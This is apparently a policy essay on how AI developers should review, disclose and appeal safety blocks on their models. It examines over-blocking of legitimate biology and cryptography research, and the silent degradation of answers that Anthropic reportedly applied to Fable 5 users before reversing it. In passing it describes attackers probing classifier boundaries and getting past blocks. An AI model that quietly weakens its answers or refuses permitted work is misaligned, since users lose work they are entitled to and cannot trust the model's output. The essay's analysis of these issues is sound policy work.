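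A safety team could object that this is unfair, since a block that works leaves no record of the attacks it prevented. The team therefore shouldn't have to prove that an attack would have happened, but it can still have biologists grade a sample of the stopped requests, test a narrower classifier and check what rival models will answer. Justice Elena Kagan made a related objection in 2021, that judges who were not scientists were displacing experts' judgement. Her point is a good reason to appoint a reviewer who understands biology, but it doesn't mean the team should review itself.

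New York had relaxed the rules for the congregations while their case was pending, but the majority ruled anyway because the governor had changed the zones eight times in under five weeks and could tighten them again without notice. A developer can change a classifier even faster, so a reviewer should finish the review even if the developer loosens the block a few days beforehand.

### Title 42

In March 2020 the CDC began issuing orders that let US border officials quickly expel migrants, including people seeking asylum, on the ground that they might spread COVID-19. The policy became known as Title 42, after the part of US law that contains the power. The statute sets no time limit and allows a suspension of entry "for such period of time as he may deem necessary" (quoted in U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2022). According to the San Diego Regional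 Chamber of Commerce (2022), the government first adopted the policy for 30 days and later extended it indefinitely.

According to CDC's *Public Health Determination and Termination* (2022), a new order in August 2021 committed the agency to reassess the policy at least every 60 days. The agency kept the policy after each of the first three reviews, although asylum seekers had been challenging it in court since January 2021. During the fourth review, in March 2022, the agency ended the policy for children travelling alone. On 1 April it decided to end the rest on 23 May, saying that the border authorities needed time to prepare (CDC, 2022).

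The policy stayed in force after May 2022 because a group of states persuaded a federal court in Louisiana that CDC had not given notice of its decision or invited public comment (Gorsuch, 2023, in *Arizona v. Mayorkas*). The states did not seriously dispute that the health justification had lapsed, but they wanted the expulsions to continue because they thought the government was doing too little about a different crisis at the border. By November 2022, officials had carried out more than 2.2 million expulsions. That month a judge in Washington struck the policy down and found that it had done little for public health (ABC News, 2022). The Supreme Court put the ruling on hold, and the policy expired on 11 May 2023 (SCOTUSblog), 405 days after CDC had decided that it was no longer necessary.

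Gorsuch wrote only for himself and was a persistent critic of pandemic restrictions, but his account identifies a real weakness in the policy's design. Regular reviews eventually produced the right answer, but CDC still could not act on it. Because the policy had a review clause but no sunset clause, its supporters only had to stop it from ending. They would probably have found it much harder to make CDC renew an order that had already lapsed.

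People can come to rely on an AI block for purposes it wasn't imposed to serve. A sales team might advertise the restricted model as the safe one, or a government might value the block for reasons unrelated to weapons. Anyone who wants to keep a block for a new reason should have to propose a new block, with its own finding of necessity. The developer should also decide at the start who can lift the block, and lifting it should need no more approvals than imposing it did.

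### Meta's removal of COVID-19 misinformation

The closest private precedent comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In January 2020 it began removing false claims about COVID-19, and its list grew to about 80 claims, including that the disease did not exist and that vaccines made people magnetic. Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million pieces of content and restored 1.3 million of them, about 5%, on appeal. The true share of mistakes may be higher, because Meta lacked the capacity to consider every appeal.

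In July 2022 Clegg (2022), Meta's president of global affairs, asked in *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies* whether removing COVID-19 misinformation was still appropriate. Meta told the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its content decisions, that reliable information had become easier to find, that vaccines and milder variants had made the disease less deadly, and that some health authorities saw the pandemic easing. The company could keep removing the claims, show them to fewer people, send them to fact-checkers or label them.

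The Oversight Board answered nine months later in *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023). It applied the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights' test for limits on free expression, which requires a restriction to be clear, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The board accepted that the Covenant does not bind companies. But Meta had promised to respect human rights, so it had to give a reasoned explanation wherever it fell short of the standard for states. An AI developer could make a similar promise about its blocks.

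The board examined milder measures to decide whether removal was necessary. Fact-checkers never reached most of the posts in their queue, and Meta could not show how far demoting a post reduced its audience. Meta had also run an experiment in which some users saw fewer labels or none, and the amount of misinformation did not change significantly. The board concluded that Meta should keep removing the claims as long as WHO's declaration of a global emergency remained in force. It also told Meta to start reassessing each of the 80 claims at published intervals, such as every three or six months. These reviews should involve a wider range of experts and give outsiders a way to object. A claim should stay on the list only if there was clear evidence that it could cause imminent physical harm.

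This put the burden of proof on Meta for future reviews, but the board did not apply the same rule in its own review. Meta had not asked the health authorities whether the claims were still false and dangerous, nor had it consulted anyone else about individual claims. The board criticised this, yet it also gave the missing work as a reason for not recommending a change, so Meta's failure to gather evidence helped to keep the policy in place. A developer could keep a block in place the same way by never testing a narrower classifier. Treating missing evidence as a reason to narrow the block would prevent this.

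WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, about two weeks after the opinion appeared. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* that it would not reassess the 80 claims, because the board's advice had assumed a continuing emergency. It would remove claims only in countries that still had an emergency, and only when someone brought the content to its attention. Meta had told the board that varying the policy by country was not feasible. It still thought so for automated removal, but it found a limited version within two months. A reviewer who is told that a narrower block is impossible should ask whether a small or manual version is possible.

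The wide policy ended mainly because Meta had tied it to a public health emergency, and WHO, which had no stake in the policy, announced that the emergency was over. This supports using conditions that someone other than the developer can verify. For a biology block, the closest available equivalent is a repeated outside test such as SecureBio's. But Meta never reassessed the claims one by one, so it missed the chance to learn which removals had been mistakes, knowledge that would have been useful in the next pandemic.

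### Choosing the reviewer

A developer has four realistic choices of reviewer:

| Reviewer | Advantage | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that imposed the block | Knows the classifier and the danger best | Judges its own work | Gathering evidence, proposing a narrower block |
| A separate internal body | Is quick and can see secret material | Shares the company's interests | The first reassessment and first renewal |
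| An outside panel | Has less to lose by ending the block | Depends on the company for information | Later renewals |
| A regulator | Can compare companies and see intelligence | Has political aims and may also prefer caution | Blocks that rest on secret evidence |

The internal reviewer must be someone who did not approve the block. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would be a poor fit, because the biology block rested partly on the risk assessment that this officer decides. A senior security or research manager from another department would be closer to what the quarantine rules require.

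The Oversight Board's review shows both the value and the limits of an outside panel. The Board put 50 questions to Meta, got full answers to 40, and revealed that Meta had not rechecked its list. But the review took nine months, which is far too slow for AI. If Anthropic had referred its biology block to such a panel on launch day, it would have received a decision in March 2027, seven months after it had narrowed the block. A developer should appoint the panel before it needs one, give the members access to confidential material in advance, and ask for a decision within, say, two weeks. Two biologists, a biosecurity specialist and someone who represents users might be enough, and small developers could share a panel. If the company overrules the panel, it should publish its reasons.

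It is less clear whether regulators should review blocks. They may hold intelligence about weapons programmes that no company can see, but they may also end up reviewing their own orders, as the CDC did in the Title 42 case. The US Commerce Department imposed the order against Fable 5 without review by other agencies. When a government orders a block, a court or an agency other than the one that issued the order should review it.

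If a block's first period is 60 days, the internal reviewer would examine it after three days and again before the first renewal. The outside panel would decide on any later renewal. Between reviews, the team would report the block's error rates every month. Some events should trigger an immediate review, such as the development of a much better classifier, a rival's release of an equally capable model without restrictions, or an attack that got past the block.

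### Relaxing a safeguard

Developers' published safety frameworks deal mostly with adding safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, which the developer must do before going further. The best-known provisions for relaxing them concern rivals with weaker safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 similarly allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk.

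OpenAI's conditions are sensible, and a developer could use most of them when relaxing a block for any reason. But both provisions cover only safeguards that have become futile, not those that stop too many harmless requests. Under rules like these, a developer must act on a dangerous test result but need not act on a high rate of false positives.

Developers relax safeguards anyway, often with little announcement. SecureBio points out that the document published with a model describes its safeguards only as they were at or just before release. After Anthropic loosened the block on Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026, the document for its next models mentioned only that the company had continued to reduce false positives. Without a public record of what developers changed and why, outsiders can't tell whether a change like this one, or the fall in Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts, was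 a careful decision or an accident.

There is a good case for making it harder to relax a safeguard than to add one, since nobody can take back a dangerous answer. That is a reason to test a change before making it and to start with the safest subjects, such as blood tests, but the decision should still have a deadline and someone responsible for it. A developer could keep a public log of each time it tightens or relaxes a safeguard, with the date, the reason, the measured effect and the role of the person who approved it. The Oversight Board asked Meta for a simpler version, a log of changes to its list of banned claims, and Meta agreed in part.

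### Signs of a failing review

A renewal with no new evidence is the easiest warning sign to spot. A reviewer can check the date of the most recent test the team cites. If every test predates the last renewal, the team has only repeated its old conclusion. Meta did something similar when it kept its list without returning to the health authorities.

A change of rationale is harder to judge because it may be honest. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a different reason for blocking virology than it had given in June for blocking almost all biology, but it explained the new reason openly and narrowed the block at the same time. It is a bad sign when a new reason appears just as the old one fails and the restriction stays as wide as before. Gorsuch made a similar accusation in the 2021 worship case, writing that officials had been "moving the goalposts" for months with benchmarks that always made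 the end of restrictions seem near. Any new reason needs a new finding of necessity, because nobody has yet tested whether it justifies the same scope.

The most serious sign is that nobody can lift the block. This can happen because the rules name no one to do it, as with the block on Fable 5, or because the person named needs agreement from several departments, any of which can stop a change by not replying. A reviewer can check this by asking who could switch to the narrower rule tomorrow and having that person do it on a test copy of the system.

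## Notice, appeal and redress

A reviewer may take weeks to narrow a block, but a researcher whose work the block has interrupted needs help the same day. The developer owes that person notice that the block affected their request, a reason, a way to contest the decision, and some compensation for what they lost. Notice comes first, because people who don't know about a block can't complain about it or try another model, as Anthropic had to relearn within two days of releasing Fable 5.

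### The hidden limits of June 2026

Besides its blocks on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, Fable 5 launched with limits on help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. It answered these requests less well than it could have, without notifying the user, rather than refusing them or passing them to Opus 4.8. The programmer Simon Willison preserved Anthropic's original description, which the company has since replaced. Willison (2026) reports in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

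Those small figures could still mean a heavy burden for a few customers. If the affected organisations sent as many requests as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI laboratories probably send far more than average, so the true share was likely lower.

Anthropic said in the system card that it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would also stop those most willing to break the terms. A spokesperson later added a national-security reason, saying the company wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). These are serious reasons, but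 the limits also protected Anthropic from its competitors. A developer that benefits from a restriction in this way has even more reason to be open about it.

Anthropic disclosed the limits in one paragraph of a 319-page document. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement left out this restriction, although it listed the other classifiers and promised to tell users whenever one of those classifiers caused a fallback.

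The hidden limit drew strong criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared for AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Some of these complaints would also have applied to a visible limit. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help competitors build frontier models, but calls hiding the limit a serious mistake.

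Hiding the limits caused additional harm because users couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see. Their frequent complaints about earlier classifiers had helped Anthropic make them more accurate. Anthropic could also have widened the limits later without outsiders noticing. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes AI safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether the limits covered their work, so the harm extended well beyond 0.03% of traffic.

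Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch. Requests that triggered the limits would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and businesses using the API would get a refusal with a reason. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden one could be narrower and let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

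The visible version was less precise. Goldman reports that the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was soon switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the commenter would never have known about the switch without the notice.

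### How much a developer can safely disclose

Developers often object that explaining a block helps people get around it. The objection is partly right, but it applies to some information much more than to the rest. For a biology block, a developer could divide the information like this:

| Information | Example | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| That the rule exists | Fable restricts some biology | Everyone, from the first day |
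| Its subject | Virology, toxicology and molecular design | Everyone, from the first day |
| That it stopped a particular request | Opus 5 answered this question under the biology rule | The user, every time |
| Its exact boundary | The threshold, the detailed rules and the test requests | The reviewer only |

Disclosing that a rule exists and what subject it covers tells an attacker very little, since they could find out anyway by asking a few questions about viruses, for example. But an attacker who knew the exact boundary could tailor a harmful request to fall just outside it. Anthropic disclosed about the right amount in August, when it named the subjects that Fable 5 still restricted and illustrated the boundary with a diagram that had no scores or sample requests.

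Notice for individual requests is a harder question. Each notice reveals a little about where the boundary lies, so someone who sends thousands of requests can learn a good deal. Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about how much secrecy would help. One argued that a capable state would soon learn to recognise weakened answers and treat them as refusals. Another replied that this might be hard for someone who had never seen the model at full strength. Secrecy may therefore have given some protection.

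Anthropic was already notifying users about its biology and cybersecurity blocks, where the danger was at least as great, so it needed a special reason to hide its blocks on AI development. The only reason it gave was that a robust classifier would have taken longer to build. A developer in that position can use a wider, visible block until the better classifier is ready. It can also limit how many requests an account may send and close accounts that are clearly testing the boundary. If it is investigating a particular account, it might reasonably delay notice to that account, but not to everyone else.

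### Notice in emergency law and platform law

Article 15(3) of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a state that derogates from the Convention to notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. In *Lawless*, the European court accepted a letter that Ireland had sent 12 days after its detention power took effect. Lawless objected that Ireland had not published the notice at home, but the court found nothing in the Convention that required it to. The duty to notify helps other states and the court supervise a derogation, but it does not ensure that the people affected hear about it.

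For a developer, the equivalent is a dated public announcement when a block starts and another when it ends. Anthropic made such an announcement when its biology block started, but disclosed its limits on AI development only in the system card. A user could not learn from either disclosure why a particular request had failed.

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must give them a statement of reasons when it restricts that content as illegal or against its terms. The statement must describe the restriction, its duration where relevant and the facts behind it, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. It must also disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to seek redress. The duty doesn't extend to deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, a useful precedent for explaining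 less to someone who floods a system with requests.

Article 20 also requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and bars them from leaving the outcome entirely to automated tools. Very small companies are exempt. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, platforms also submit their statements of reasons to a public database after removing personal data. Large companies can evidently produce large numbers of individual statements, although many will be brief and standardised.

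Neither article clearly covers a safety block on a chatbot. Article 17 applies to hosting services and Article 20 to online platforms, according to the contents list of the *Digital Services Act*. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first such designation for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). It had been unclear whether a service that composes answers instead of listing links could count as a search engine, though Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that it should. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

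Being a search engine does not in itself make ChatGPT a host or an online platform. A chatbot that stores conversations might count as a hosting service, and a gallery where users publish their own chatbots might count as a platform. Even then, blocking a private question with a classifier is rather different from removing a post from a website. The search engine designation may still matter for over-blocking, because the largest search engines must assess their effects on fundamental rights, including the freedom to receive information. It covers only ChatGPT, so it places no such duty on Anthropic for Fable 5.

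### AI laws require reports on danger

The main rules written for frontier AI do not fill this gap, because none requires developers to report how many harmless requests their safeguards stop. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, asks developers of the most capable models to describe their risks and safeguards to regulators and to report serious incidents.

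SB 53 comes closest to requiring notice and appeal. A developer releasing a new frontier model must publish any general restrictions on the model's use and a way for people to contact the company. The paragraph in Fable 5's system card about hidden limits would probably have met the first requirement, although it gave no notice to the users whose answers were weaker. Being able to contact the company also doesn't give users a right of appeal.

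These laws give developers an incentive to restrict too much. If a company's safeguards miss an attack, it may have to report the attack within days, but it does not have to report blocking a whole profession for a year. Legislators had good reason to start with catastrophes, but they could correct this imbalance with little added burden by requiring developers to publish a false-positive rate for each restricted subject.

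### The notice users get now

By November Anthropic's notices were reasonably good. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users of its apps see a message about the switch and a label showing which model wrote the answer. They can turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses instead and they can reword the request. For businesses using the programming interface, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories a refusal may carry, such as "bio" or "frontier_llm", along with a short explanation.

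Explanations for blocked requests are usually too general to help. In Anthropic's cybersecurity example, the user learns only that the request "could enable cyber harm", and some refusals include no category. The classifiers also examine files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so a block may result from something the user never typed. A notice that identified whether the user's message or an attached file triggered the block would save much guesswork without revealing which words were responsible.

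The notice may also fail to reach the person relying on the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that testers using Anthropic's coding tool had to search a separate log to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had answered. For about an hour after a fallback, a business's requests in the same conversation may go straight to the older model without a new marker, although the response still names the model. A hospital's software might record that name and never show it to the doctor. Developers should require businesses that build on their models to pass the notice on.

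The notice's tone matters too, because nearly everyone a classifier stops has done nothing wrong. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* found a mistaken cybersecurity block jarring and even slightly offensive. A better notice for a virologist might read: "Our biology rule covers this request, so Opus 5 answered it. The rule also stops many legitimate requests. It expires on 7 February 2027 unless we renew it. You can ask us to check this decision or apply for research access." The date is based on the six-month period suggested earlier for the rest of the biology block. Anthropic has not set an expiry date.

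### Contesting a decision

Anthropic's apps have a "Send feedback" button for mistaken blocks. Anthropic says that these reports help it narrow the safeguards, but doesn't promise a reply or a second decision. On its help page, it directs security specialists to a verification programme. It tells biologists only that it plans to "consider ways" to open up access, although by November they could already apply for vetted access. A biologist who reads the help page after a block may therefore not learn that vetted access is available.

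The appeal process should depend on the complaint. A patient might say that a question about a blood test has nothing to do with toxicology. The developer can check that from the text alone. It should first use a slower, more careful classifier and then, if the user still disagrees, a human reviewer. A vaccine researcher might accept that the question concerns virology but say that the work is legitimate. The developer can't verify that from the text, so it should pass the complaint to the staff who handle vetted access.

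The number of complaints is a difficulty, and even Meta couldn't consider every appeal against its COVID-19 removals. But the workload may be manageable. If a classifier stopped 200,000 harmless requests a day (an invented figure), users complained about 1% of them, and each complaint took three minutes to review, the developer would need 100 hours of staff time a day, or about 13 people working eight-hour shifts. Automated checks could settle many complaints before they reached staff. When a complaint succeeds, the developer should add the request to the classifier's training data, so that one person's appeal helps others with the same problem.

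### Reciprocity and billing

In *Principles for the Justification of Public Health Intervention* (2002), the physician Ross Upshur included reciprocity among four principles. Under reciprocity, a society that asks some people to bear a burden for everyone's protection should help them bear it, for example by compensating them for lost income or time. A person in quarantine needs food and a job to return to, and is more likely to cooperate if they have both.

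A blocked researcher bears a much lighter burden, and a company could object that the block protects the public, not the company. But the company also benefits, since blocking biology let Anthropic start selling Fable 5 about two months sooner. It seems fair for some of that gain to go to the people whose work was blocked. A laboratory that loses a long piece of work has a stronger claim than a patient who gets a good answer from Opus 5 and needs nothing more.

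Anthropic's billing has moved in the opposite direction. In an earlier version of *Refusals and fallback*, a request that Fable 5 refused before producing any output was free and did not count against the customer's usage limits. By September 2026 it counted against those limits, and customers also had to pay if the refusal concerned biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Suppose that reading a long research file costs $1 with Fable 5 and 50 cents with Opus 5, in line with their relative prices. A biologist who turns to Opus 5 after Fable 5 refuses pays $1.50 plus the cost of the answer, instead of the 50 cents plus the answer that going straight to Opus 5 would have cost. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund, but only of the extra cost of storing the conversation for the second model.

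Anthropic says it charges for these refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to defeat its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives. Charging is a sensible deterrent, since someone who sends a million test requests will pay for all of them. The argument about false positives is weaker, because Anthropic's August announcement defined a false positive as a block on a request outside the restricted area. A virologist designing a vaccine is working inside that area, so Anthropic can block the request and charge for it without counting a false positive.

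A milder rule would deter attackers about as well. Anthropic could charge only after, say, 50 refusals in a day, and refund anyone whose complaint succeeds. It should also stop charging for answers it cuts off. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through an answer, the customer pays for the text produced so far, even though Anthropic tells developers to discard that text if no other model takes over.

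Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, and most of the researchers supported so far have worked in biology. These grants are generous, but they don't amount to compensation for the block, because the amount does not depend on what a researcher has lost to it and the programme's rules make Anthropic's selection decisions "final and binding".

Faster review would probably be worth more to many researchers than credits. A laboratory whose project the block has stopped could get a decision on vetted access within a week, ahead of applicants who are only curious about the model. Priority should affect only the speed of the review. If being blocked also made approval easier, a malicious applicant could trigger a few refusals to improve their chances.

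Publishing error rates would take even less work. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks could mean a fall from 40% of harmless requests to 6%, or from 2% to 0.3%, and a biologist choosing a model needs to know which is closer. Since Anthropic already uses its measurements of false positives to decide whom to charge, it could publish them each month, by subject, with the number of complaints it received and upheld. The share of harmful requests that get through should go only to the reviewer, because attackers could use it to choose which subject to try.

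## Drafting a restriction order: cryptography in December 2026

On 8 December 2026, Anthropic began blocking requests for new ways to break widely used encryption. It announced the block in a short product update that gave no end date and named no reviewer. The danger was serious, since researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. But much of this mathematics is a subject of ordinary university research, and the people who study it are the ones who test whether new encryption is safe.

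### What the companies found

Anthropic used to publish this kind of work. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to improve attacks on two algorithms. One was HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other was a deliberately weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's stored data. Neither attack affected any system in use.

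The later findings do concern encryption in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had told the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Google had made similar but lesser progress and that private talks with the government had been going on since the summer. By this account, the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

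Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, who runs the network company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the danger covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These are the two older families of algorithms that computers use to agree on secret keys and check signatures. Cryptographers designed the post-quantum replacements to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects US government secrets, urged operators of national-security systems to speed up the switch immediately. Those operators already faced a 1 January deadline under the agency's own rules (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

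These secret findings are separate from four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. The papers concern lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, and describe an attack that needs a quantum computer. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) judges that it would take "computational resources of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems this way. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it had assessed the published results and remained confident in its standards. The secret findings affect some of the encryption now in use, while the published ones affect its replacements, and only in theory. An order that cited "recent AI discoveries in cryptography" would fail to distinguish between these two dangers.

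### Limits on publishing, research and answers

Within about a week, companies and officials had imposed or reportedly requested limits on three different activities.

Anthropic and OpenAI limited publication. They restricted access to their findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The limits on the companies' own research are less certain. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The agency disputed such reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Separately, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to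 Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*). OpenAI declined to comment.

Anthropic's 8 December block limits what its models will answer for customers. In the joint statement, OpenAI promised similar safeguards but gave no details.

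Goldwasser supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing research. People come to trust encryption because it survives attacks, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a stake in the field, but the argument doesn't depend on that stake.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser with approval in their statement, and in the same paragraph promised to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The two positions are compatible, because a company can supervise its own researchers far more closely than its customers. But if only a few companies and agencies may use the strongest models to test encryption, most researchers doing the open scrutiny that Goldwasser wants to protect will have to work without those models.

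### The case for secrecy

There is a strong case for keeping the findings themselves secret. A software maker can often fix a bug in days, but the only fix for a weakness in the underlying mathematics may be to replace the algorithm everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying and still expect their own switch to last into the first half of 2027, and a hospital with old equipment may need much longer. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and publishing the method now could help them read those messages. Even the dates of discovery might help them, because they could suggest how long it takes to find such a weakness.

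Secrecy also partly supports the block on answers. People now know there is something to find, which makes looking for it more attractive. Withholding a paper achieves little if a customer can ask a public model to rediscover its contents.

The secrecy has also done harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the speculation that arose without published findings, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Prince's advice suggests a reasonable compromise, which is to tell people what to replace but not why. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the block on answers is necessary, so at least one independent reviewer has to see the findings.

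### What Claude now refuses

Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* says that the company expanded its safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to cover research aimed at finding new attacks on widely used cryptography, including today's standard algorithms, their post-quantum replacements and the design of secure communication protocols. Anthropic also changed its Usage Policy, which customers must follow, to prohibit using Claude to develop such attacks or to solve the mathematical problems that the encryption relies on. CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* confirms that the policy took effect immediately.

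Read literally, the policy prohibits more than the safeguards block. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, so a mathematician who uses Claude to look for a faster factoring method could violate the policy, even on an older model that answers the request.

Anthropic does not intend to restrict adding encryption to an app, finding bugs in cryptographic code or replacing outdated settings. It concedes that the safeguards may also block the design of new cryptography and overlapping research in number theory and computational complexity (the study of how hard problems are to solve). The safeguards apply even to security professionals in its vetted-access programme.

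In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay on the University of Michigan's website, Paul Grubbs (2026) reports that frontier models have begun refusing to help with colleagues' ordinary academic work, including some that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears "nothing short of a catastrophe" for public research. Grubbs argues that the restrictions could give the NSA the control over independent cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century. The reports are anecdotal, and some refusals predate Anthropic's announcement, so it is unclear how many this block caused.

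The timing makes the loss worse. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that AI had become good at code-breaking at almost the best possible time, because the world was still choosing and installing new algorithms. If outside researchers can't use the best tools to test those algorithms, a flaw may go unnoticed until everyone depends on them.

Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, or 6 in 100,000. If research cryptographers accounted for 5 sessions in 100,000, the block could stop every one of their sessions and still stay below that figure. Anthropic gave no estimate for Fable or Mythos.

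### A model order

The order below is an illustration written for a developer in Anthropic's position on 8 December. No company or agency has issued it, and its numbers are proposals.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat and evidence | A state or trained team could use a public model to find a practical attack on encryption in use. The evidence is the weaknesses reported to the government, the attacks published in July, and tests of whether each public model can rediscover the weaknesses. Details are in a confidential annex. |
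| Scope | New or improved attacks on RSA, elliptic curves, AES, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, plus a safety margin of closely related mathematics. The rule covers Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Stopped requests fall back to Opus 5. |
| Carve-outs | Teaching, including attacks already published; finding and fixing bugs; choosing, installing and testing replacement algorithms in real systems. |
| Exemptions | Verified researchers, including individuals. Decisions take 2 working days for work on post-quantum algorithms and 14 days for work on older ones. Researchers must report any practical attack to NIST before publishing it. |
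| First period | 60 days, from 8 December 2026 to 6 February 2027. |
| Lifting conditions | The safety margin ends early if a new classifier stops at least 190 of 200 harmful test requests and no more than 10 of 500 harmless ones. The reviewer holds both sets. |
| Default at expiry | The safety margin ends. Direct requests for attacks on the five named families stay blocked until 6 August 2027. |
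| Reviewer | A senior manager outside the safeguards team, after 3 days. Three outside experts with access to the annex decide on any renewal within 14 days. |
| Error measures | Each month, publish the share of harmless requests stopped among regular users of cryptography, and the complaints received and upheld. A share above 5% triggers a review. Only the reviewer sees the rate of missed attacks. |
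| Notice text | "Our cryptanalysis rule covers this request, so Opus 5 answered it. The rule also stops legitimate research, and a block does not mean you broke our policy. It narrows on 6 February 2027 unless we renew it. You can ask us to check this decision or apply for research access." |

Tests of public models matter most for the finding of necessity, because unreleased models found the weaknesses and a released one may be unable to. The developer can give each public model the same problem, with as much computing power as a rich customer could buy, and see how far it gets. If Opus 5.5 makes no progress, the case for blocking it is weak. Until those tests are done, the July attacks are a reason to take the danger seriously, because they came from a model that Anthropic had introduced in April. The developer should also test Opus 5 before using it as the fallback.

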